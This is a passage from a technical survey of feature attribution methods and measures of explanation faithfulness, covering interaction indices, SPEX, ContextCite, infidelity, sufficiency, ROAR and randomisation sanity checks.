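To find how much a linear fit misses, we replace each zi with a sign si, which is +1 if the mask keeps the feature and −1 if it removes it. Since zi = (1 + si)/2, the running example becomes

2.5 + 2·s1 + 0.5·s2 + 0.5·s3 + 0.5·s2·s3.

Over equally weighted masks, every product of signs averages zero, and so does the product of any two different terms. The variance of the outputs is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, which is 4 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 4.75. The best linear function keeps the constant and the single-sign terms. Its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms it omits, which is 0.25, so it explains about 95 percent of the variance. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the same argument for fits that allow interactions up to a chosen size.

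The 95 percent figure is high largely because of feature 1. If x1 were 1 instead of 4, the interaction would leave the same error of 0.25, but the total variance would be 1 and the linear fit would explain only 75 percent of it. Interactions among more features are harder to approximate. When the output is a single product of k features, the best linear fit explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance, which is 67 percent for two features, 43 percent for three and 16 percent for five.

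### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, its expansion is z1 + z2 − 2·z1·z2. Each feature gets 1 from its own term and −1 from half of the interaction term, so both Shapley values are zero, even though removing either feature changes the output from 0 to 1.

The exclusive-or of two features can be written as 0.5 − 0.5·s1·s2, where each s is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is masked. This function has no single-feature terms, so the best linear fit over equally weighted masks is the constant 0.5, which explains none of the variance. Occluding one feature at a time, starting with both present, gives each a weight of −1. With an offset of 2, those weights match three of the four outputs.

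| Features kept | Exclusive-or | Shapley values, offset 0 | Occlusion, offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No additive model matches all four values. In an additive model, the values for the two single-feature masks must have the same sum as the values for the empty and full masks, but here the first pair sums to 2 and the second to 0.

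The zero scores also depend on the baseline. If the removed features take their values from all four possible inputs with equal probability, each Shapley value is −0.25, and together they account for the difference between the output of 0 and the average output of 0.5. Averaging does not solve the problem in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) averages in this way and constructs Boolean classifiers whose Shapley values are misleading about which features are relevant, meaning that they belong to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

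Kang and colleagues give a similar example from language. A sentiment classifier scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but masking "never" makes the score negative. Methods that assign one score per word give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. The positive score for "never" correctly describes the effect of removing the word, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the word is favourable by itself.

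### Dividing Taylor terms

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* derives the same subset terms by expanding the model in powers of each feature's distance from the baseline and grouping the terms by the features they contain. For any set S of two or more features, the terms that contain exactly those features add up to a(S). An attribution method then amounts to a rule for dividing the terms among the features. For example, the function x1²·x2 at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, has a single term, and four of the rules give different attributions for it.

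| Method | What feature i gets from a term | Scores for x1²·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | An equal share | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | A share proportional to its exponent | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Occlusion | The whole term | 1, 1 |
| Gradient × input | The term times its exponent | 2, 1 |

The last row takes the slopes for gradient × input at x, while the paper takes them at the baseline. Both slopes of x1²·x2 are zero at the baseline, so the paper's rule would attribute 0 to each feature.

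The paper proposes three principles for dividing effects faithfully among features. Each feature should get all of its independent effect, an interaction should be credited only to the features involved in it, and those features' shares should add up to the whole interaction. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's standard rule satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third because it credits the full interaction to every feature involved.

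These principles rule out double counting, but they do not ensure that a reader learns about the interaction. For example, the Shapley values of zero for exclusive-or satisfy all three. The Taylor account also requires a smooth model, so the paper replaces ReLUs with a smooth approximation, whereas the formula for a(S) needs only the model's outputs.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Interaction indices score groups of features as well as single features. *Faith-Shap* limits the group size and fits all the scores together by least squares, weighted by the Shapley kernel. With groups of up to two features, it scores exclusive-or as 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair, which reproduces every output. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), the fit is exact whenever the function's expansion has no terms with more features than the limit.

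An explanation that scores only single features and pairs still has to divide the credit for larger interactions among them. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6. The Shapley-Taylor index, another extension of Shapley values, gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. Both sets of scores sum to the output of 1, but only Faith-Shap assigns each feature an effect of its own.

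These indices also take a lot of computation, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by fitting decision trees to a sample of the model's outputs on masked inputs, then calculating the trees' indices exactly. Across 54 datasets, their estimates had lower error than those of earlier methods. The method can also correct for the difference between the trees and the model, but with n features and groups of up to k, this helps mainly when n is below 30 or the number of model runs is far above n^(k−1). For 100 features and groups of up to three, n^(k−1) is 10,000.

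### Sparse linear surrogates for language models

How much these terms matter depends on the model and the task. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) argue for leaving them out. Their method identifies which sentences in a language model's context led it to generate a given statement. It deletes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the original statement each time, and fits a linear model with the Lasso. *TracLLM* (2025) describes ContextCite as LIME with equal weights for all samples.

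In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one. A fit to 32 masked contexts captured this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. With 32 masked contexts, their method, ContextCite, matched or outperformed attention weights, gradient norms, text similarity and occlusion.

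Part of this success comes from the choice of output. ContextCite fits the logit of the probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p itself. Suppose the odds of a statement are 0.01 without two particular sentences, and each sentence multiplies the odds by ten. The effects on the logit then add up exactly. The probability, however, is about 0.01 with neither sentence, 0.09 with either one and 0.50 with both, which implies an interaction of 0.33. Whether an interaction appears therefore depends on the output scale as well as the model.

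Sparse fits can also fail for lack of data. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 masked versions of each conversation. These were too few to determine all the weights, and the Lasso returned only a few non-zero ones. More samples would help with this, but they would not let a linear model represent an interaction.

Measuring the effect of removing each sentence alone does not require interaction terms. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all of these effects at once.

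### SPEX

Kang and colleagues measured what linear surrogates miss. Their method, SPEX, looks for a small number of large terms in the sign expansion without listing every possible group of features. An earlier method, from *Learning to Understand* (2024), searched for the product terms a(S) instead, but they report that noise made it fail in practice. Errors accumulate in the coefficient of a five-feature product because it adds and subtracts 32 outputs, whereas a sign coefficient is an average, which reduces the effect of errors.

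SPEX chooses masks that sort the coefficients into bins, then measures the total of each bin. If one coefficient dominates a bin, shifting the masks changes the sign of the total in a way that identifies the features involved. SPEX decodes these sign changes with an error-correcting code, which tolerates noise in the measurements. It then subtracts the term it has found and repeats the search.

The tests used a small classifier for film reviews (DistilBERT) and Llama-3.2-3B for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. The features were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table gives R², the share of variance explained, on 10,000 new random masks per input.

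| Task and number of features | Linear | Linear plus pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | Not run | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.44 | Not run | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | Not run | 0.63 |

Interactions clearly matter on the shorter inputs, where pairwise interactions alone raise R² by 0.14 to 0.25. The gains are smaller on long inputs, and SPEX leaves about half of the variance unexplained on the longer DROP passages. The models are small and date from 2019 to 2024, so the percentages may differ for the much larger models in use in 2026.

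These results are compatible with ContextCite's success on HotpotQA, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured whether the weights rank masked contexts correctly, which is easier than predicting the outputs. For a least-squares fit, an R² of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.73 between predicted and actual outputs.

Shapley values did far worse, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. A negative R² means that always predicting the average output would have been better. Nearly all random masks of a long text keep about half the words, and the outputs for these masks may vary little. Shapley values must match the outputs for the full and empty texts, so their predictions for these masks can all be too high or too low. This lowers R² drastically even if the words are ranked well.

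SPEX takes a lot of compute. It used about 28,000 to 31,000 model runs for an input with 64 to 127 sentences, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 for ContextCite.

### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same fit with about a tenth as many model runs. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The method then converts the trees into sign terms and keeps the largest.

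The tests covered reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. On average, the method's fit was about 15 to 25 percent better than the Lasso's. The Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, which suggests that missing interactions limited it more than lack of data.

ProxySPEX relies on a hierarchy: when a group of features has a large term, its subsets tend to have large terms too. Butler and colleagues examined 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they dropped one feature from a large term, the term for the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80 percent of the time. Any product of features creates such a hierarchy. In the running example, 2·z2·z3 produces the terms 0.5·s2 and 0.5·s3 as well as 0.5·s2·s3.

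Exclusive-or has no such hierarchy, because its only term besides the constant is the interaction between its two features. A tree that chooses one feature at a time gains nothing from splitting on either feature first. In simulations with large terms but no hierarchy, Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly. So exclusive-or, the hardest case for a linear explanation, is also hard for a method designed to find interactions.

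Additive models can also miss interactions between other kinds of inputs, such as training tasks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) predicts how the choice of training tasks affects a model's performance. A surrogate that represents interactions between tasks had a 25 percent higher correlation with the measured effects of leaving out single tasks than linear surrogates did.

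### The cost to the reader

Interaction terms can reveal behaviour that single-feature scores miss. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, then asked whether "you should not pull the lever" was true. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92 percent of the time. Shapley values highlighted the two occurrences of "trolley". The interaction method SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

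But a full list of interactions is long. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX used about 82 terms on average, while ProxySPEX needed about 200 for its best fit. Both are far above the ten or so features that LIME's designers thought a person could handle. A sign term is also hard to interpret, because its contribution changes sign each time the mask removes another of its features. Rewriting it as products does not shorten the list, since a sign term with five features becomes 32 product terms. Both research groups acknowledge that interactions are slow or difficult to read.

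Kang and colleagues also checked whether the interactions made sense to people. HotpotQA marks the sentences needed to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of them than two other interaction indices. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations are a flat list. Agreement with the list shows that SPEX found the relevant sentences, but not that people would combine them the way its interaction terms describe.

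Butler and colleagues show that a method can use interactions without displaying them. They fit the interaction terms first and then use integer programming to choose the features whose joint removal should change the output most. These features had over 20 percent more influence on the output than those the Lasso selected. The same approach can choose which features to keep. The earlier redundancy example, 5·max(z1, z2) + 2·z3, expands to 5·z1 + 5·z2 − 5·z1·z2 + 2·z3. With a limit of two features, the negative term prevents the program from choosing both copies, so it lists only feature 3 and one copy, without the interaction between the copies.

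## What it means for an attribution to be faithful

The features whose joint removal changes an output most are not always the ones that best reproduce it on their own. Which of the two lists is faithful to the model depends on what faithfulness requires. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer instead to the model's behaviour for a particular input.

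These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same attributions. For example, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Both sets of scores could be faithful to the networks' reasoning, but the networks' behaviour cannot justify the difference because it is identical. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests avoid this problem by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

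Nobody can observe a reasoning process directly, so evaluators rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Even a definition in terms of behaviour has to specify what a score means. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) define faithfulness separately for a score's sign and its size. In their local definition, a positive score is faithful if a small increase in the feature raises the output and a small decrease lowers it. An explanation with only zero scores passes this test, so they add a stronger version in which a zero score means that small changes have no effect. For size, they require scores to be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes. They conclude that gradients are the best choice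 for differentiable models with continuous features, but a definition based on removing features would favour other methods.

### Completeness and stability

Completeness constrains only the sum of the weights. In the running example, f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (4, 1, 1), the weights 0, 3 and 3 add up to the output of 6, but the weight of 0 implies that removing feature 1 has no effect, when removing it lowers the output by 4. The occlusion scores 4, 2 and 2 add up to 8 rather than the output of 6, but each equals the drop in output from removing that feature alone.

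Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) treat stability, faithfulness and low complexity as separate criteria. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations* that the most stable explanation gives every input the same scores. Such an explanation need not have anything to do with the model. Potyka and colleagues add that we should demand stable scores only when the model itself is stable.

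Yeh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it both more stable and more faithful by their measure, infidelity. For gradients on handwritten digits, averaging cut the largest change in the explanation from 0.86 to 0.23 and the infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For integrated gradients on small colour photographs, infidelity fell only from 16.03 to 15.90.

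### Plausibility to people

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for that prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it reflects the model's reasoning.

Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to distrust predictions with punctuation highlighted, although the highlighted words had no special role in the prediction. For the same reason, they exclude human judgements of explanation quality and human-provided correct answers from tests of faithfulness. By this standard, the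 people who rated PGM-Explainer's highlighted digits were judging plausibility. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

Measures of plausibility and faithfulness can also give different results. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. For a film-review classifier, they compared LIME with attention weights, which the network uses to combine information from different words.

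| Ranking of words | Agreement with human markings | Average drop in probability when the top words go |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Attention agreed better with people, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest had more effect on the classifier.

### Truth about the data

A faithful weight can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. In the earlier two-sensor example, where x1 = signal + noise and x2 = noise, the model x1 − x2 gives x2 a weight of −1. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction but contains no information about the signal by itself. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. A doctor who took that probe's weight as a sign of disease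 in the unaffected region would be wrong.

The weight of −1 still describes the model correctly. A known correction for linear models multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If signal and noise are independent and each has variance 1, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected scores are 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for x1 and 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 for x2. These scores are each feature's covariance with the model's output, so they describe which features vary with the output in the data.

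Gjølbye and colleagues extend the correction to non-linear models by applying it to a local linear fit, such as LIME's. In their example, the features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on the sign of s1·s2. The function (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3) equals s1·s2. Its slope with respect to x3 is s1 − s2, which is almost never zero, but the corrected score for x3 is zero.

They describe their method as faithful to the model because it starts by fitting the model's outputs instead of the true labels. But the corrected score of zero would wrongly imply that changing x3 alone has no effect. The correction makes the score a better description of the data but a worse description of how the model responds to changes in its inputs.

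### Infidelity and its best weights

Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well the weights predict changes in the output. Let I be a random perturbation, the list of amounts to subtract from the features of x. With weights w on the raw feature values,

infidelity(w) = E[ (w·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where E is the average over perturbations. The weights predict a drop of w·I, the model's actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I), and lower infidelity is better.

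For a given distribution of perturbations, the best weights are

w* = (E[I·Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[ I·(f(x) − f(x − I)) ],

where I·Iᵀ is the table of products of the perturbation's entries. This is a least-squares regression of the actual drops on the perturbations, without an offset. If E[I·Iᵀ] has no inverse, many sets of weights are equally good.

Several familiar methods minimise infidelity for different perturbations.

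| Perturbation | Weights with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features move to the baseline b together | Any w for which the products wi·(xi − bi) add up to f(x) − f(b) |
| One feature changes by a tiny amount | The gradient |
| One feature becomes zero | Occlusion scores divided by the feature values |
| A random set of features becomes zero, drawn from the Shapley kernel | Shapley values divided by the feature values |

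The last row also requires an exact match when all the features become zero. In the first row, completeness is a perfect score on a test with only one perturbation.

A method can therefore be optimal on one test and poor on another. In the running example, the occlusion scores are 4, 2 and 2, while the Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1.

| Test | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
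|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature, chosen at random | 0 | 0.67 |
| Remove all three features | 4 | 0 |

In experiments by Yeh and colleagues, the method with the lowest infidelity also depended on how the inputs were perturbed. When they removed random squares of pixels from images of handwritten digits, the explanation that minimises infidelity for those squares scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for KernelSHAP and 1.88 for integrated gradients. When they drew the perturbations as SHAP does, SHAP had the lowest infidelity.

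They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. Each input combined a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption. One model relied only on the picture and another only on the caption, and 16 people tried to identify the model from an explanation. The participants were right 88 percent of the time with the explanation that minimises infidelity, and 47 to 53 percent of the time, about chance, with three gradient-based explanations. However, the perturbations for the best explanation removed either the left or right half of the input, and the caption filled one of those halves, so the explanation was tailored to the question the participants had to answer.

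### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues use two measures that apply to a selected set of features R and ignore the sizes of the weights:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed)

Here f is the probability of the class the model predicts for x. Low sufficiency is good because it means the selected features alone nearly reproduce the prediction, and high comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depends on those features. To apply the measures to a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and average the results.

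The two measures can rank different features highest. In the earlier redundancy example, the output is f = 5·max(z1, z2) + 2·z3, which equals 7 when the mask keeps all three features.

| Selected features | Output with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

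Features 1 and 3 are enough to reproduce the prediction, but when they are removed, feature 2 still supplies the 5. Removing features 1 and 2 eliminates the 5, but those two features alone do not reproduce the prediction. A ranking by Shapley values selects features 1 and 2, so it scores better on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the measures rank in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent. Their proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20, where removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is the average error over these four removals, and the other two measures use the two features with the largest weights.

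| Weights | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first set of weights has a perfect score on infidelity and the worst scores on the other two measures. Adding a feature never lowers the model's output in this example, so the measures can conflict even when the model isn't erratic.

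### Removing features and retraining

All these measures run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A fall in the output might then reflect the strangeness of the input instead of the importance of the missing features. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address this with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

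1. Compute an explanation for every training and test input.
2. Replace a fixed share of each input's features, starting with the highest-ranked.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy on the altered test inputs.

A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues repeat the training five times for each method and each share of features removed, so the test takes a lot of compute.

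*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that integrated gradients did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying completeness. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients.

These results are weak evidence of unfaithfulness because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is not the one that the explanation describes, and it can get the same information from another feature. Suppose x2 is always a copy of x1 in the data, and the original model uses only x1. A faithful explanation gives all the credit to x1. But a model retrained without x1 can learn to use x2, so its accuracy does not fall and ROAR gives the explanation a bad score.

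ROAR also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought the method level with the two best in the test. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. Blurring a finished heatmap uses no further information about the model, so the improvement probably doesn't come from a better account of what the model does.

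### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree because they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments. Infidelity averages the squared error of the predicted change in output over random perturbations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output for a single altered input, with the selected features removed. Bhatt and colleagues' measure is the correlation, across random sets of features of a fixed size, between the sum of their weights and the drop in output. Because correlation ignores scale, doubling every weight leaves the result unchanged.

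They describe eight measures in this way and sort them into three groups by what they require of an explanation. In one group, the weights must predict or track changes in the output. In another, changing the selected features must have a large effect. In the third, the selected features must preserve the output, or changing the others must have little effect.

On this view, faithfulness is a single requirement, that an explanation make a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but it is incomplete because a list of weights does not determine what the claim is. The scores 4, 2 and 2 could be read as predicting the effect of removing each feature, as ranking the features, or only as identifying the most important one. Looking for one correct measure will not settle which reading to use, so people who use explanations need to justify a particular reading for their purpose.

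This argument by Shanklin and colleagues depends partly on which measures they include. Their framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs for x and for altered inputs, so it excludes ROAR and any test of internal computation. The measures share a standard of accuracy partly because the framework requires one. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to these tests and accept that people could also disagree about which facts an explanation has to match.

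### Reasons for refusing a loan

Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice lists the principal reasons, which must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares.

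Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons for a reference profile near the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and is supposed to show where the application fell short. One of the regulator's example methods compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but the researchers illustrated it with a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

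They find no such agreement about interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the score for default risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice listing the two largest names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

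Applying the two measures of DeYoung and colleagues to this example does not settle the choice. The applicant's score is 9.5 above the reference.

| Reasons named | Drop when both take reference values | Score above the reference when only they differ from it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, missed payments | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 |

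Sufficiency favours the notice based on Shapley values, while comprehensiveness favours one that names missed payments and either of the interacting factors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, as occlusion does, would not work in general either. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit for it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't prescribe how to treat interactions, but they ask lenders who use Shapley values to explain why equal division should determine what they tell applicants.

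### Inputs outside the training data

ROAR is designed to avoid unfamiliar inputs, but most measures of faithfulness use them. For example, suppose that f = x1 + 10·(x1 − x2)² and that x2 always equals x1 in the training data. The squared term is then zero for every training input, so training never tests it. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Setting x1 to zero raises it to 10, and setting x2 to zero raises it to 11, so occlusion gives scores of −9 and −10. The gradient gives 1 and 0. The occlusion scores correctly describe f, but they reflect a part of the function that has no effect on predictions for realistic inputs.

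Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call such explanations "socially misaligned" in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. People expect an explanation to convey what the model learned from its data, but the explanation's scores may depend on factors they do not expect to matter.

Unfamiliar inputs also make the measures easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that recognises whether an input is a whole text, an extracted explanation or the remaining words, so the system can respond differently to each. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking of words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classification score stayed at 58.2.

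One reply is that the model's response to a strange input is still part of its behaviour. Hase and colleagues concede that the model might have responded differently if it had been trained on such inputs, but point out that it would then have been a different model. This reply is strongest when the model may encounter strange inputs in use, such as when a sensor fails or someone tampers with the data, but it does not help a reader who wants to know which features matter for ordinary inputs.

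Another reply is to use conditional removal, which keeps the altered inputs realistic, but realistic data may not show which of two related features a model uses. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give low scores to members of an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes in the data. A local approximation that uses income and ignores ethnicity may fit the model well and make it appear unbiased. They point out that sampling only from the data distribution makes this problem worse. Only unusual inputs, such as a high-income member of the group, show that the model uses ethnicity.

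### Agreement and validity

A further response is to train the model on the kinds of altered inputs that will later test its explanations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition. They call an attribution faithful for a given model, family of interventions and tolerance if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
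- **Validity:** the model has been trained on the altered inputs that the interventions produce, or explicitly regularised for them.

By this definition, occlusion and SHAP usually fail the validity condition, because standard training does not prepare a model for zero vectors or random words in place of the removed words. If users care about the effect of removing a word, gradients fail the agreement condition, because the slope at x need not predict that effect. They could meet it if the interventions were small changes in a continuous feature.

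The language model Steerling-8B learns to reconstruct text in which a mask token has replaced some of the words, so the same token can represent a missing word in an explanation. A word's score is the drop in the output's logit when the mask token replaces that word. The model trained this way was still competitive. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

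The mask token addresses validity, but agreement still depends on the interventions. Agreement is automatic when one word is masked, because the score is the measured effect, but the scores for several words may not add up to the effect of masking them together. In the running example, the occlusion scores for features 2 and 3 add up to 4, but removing both lowers the output by only 2. Training on every possible mask would not change this, because the error comes from the interaction between the two features.

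The approach also does not help someone who has to explain an existing model that was not trained on masked inputs. Fine-tuning the model on such inputs would change it, so the explanation would describe the new version instead of the one that made the prediction.

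## Whether the additive form makes an explanation faithful

Someone who has to explain an existing model will usually turn to a standard method such as SHAP or integrated gradients. The reasoning that leads from such a method to a trusted explanation has three parts:

1. The method produces an additive explanation model g.
2. g matches the model f over some neighbourhood of the input x.
3. This match supports the conclusion the user draws, for example that f relies on a certain feature.

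Suppose a credit model f refuses an applicant, SHAP gives the applicant's income a negative score, and an analyst concludes that a higher income would have helped. The additive form guarantees only that the score is a number in the formula for the explanation g, which would also be true of a random score. To justify the conclusion, the analyst needs evidence that g reproduces the outputs of f on a known set of altered inputs, and a reason to think those outputs show what a higher income would do.

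### Replacing the model with a random one

The same explanation cannot be faithful to two models that behave differently on the same inputs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency methods. They computed maps for trained image networks, replaced the learned parameters with random numbers, and computed the maps again. A randomized network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the trained network learned.

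In one version of the test, they randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input. In another, they randomised one layer at a time. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared these networks' maps with those of normally trained networks. The networks classified ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

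The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in these tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomized. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Yet guided backpropagation gives every pixel a number, so it fits the additive formula as well as the plain gradient does.

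Results for integrated gradients and gradient × input were mixed. A bird in one photograph was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A four-pixel image shows why gradient × input can produce similar heatmaps for different models. If the pixels are (1, 1, 0, 0) and a linear model has the weights (0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 0.9), gradient × input gives 0.5, −0.8, 0 and 0. With the random weights (−0.6, 0.7, −0.2, 0.4), it gives −0.6, 0.7, 0 and 0. A heatmap of absolute values highlights the first two pixels both times. Both sets of scores are correct for their models, because a black pixel contributes nothing when the baseline is black. But a heatmap in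 which a bird appears bright does not show that the network has found the bird, since a random network produces nearly the same heatmap.

Passing the test does not establish a match either. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. For example, a method that computed arbitrary scores from a network's parameters would pass, because its scores would change each time the parameters were randomised.

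### Disputes over the randomisation tests

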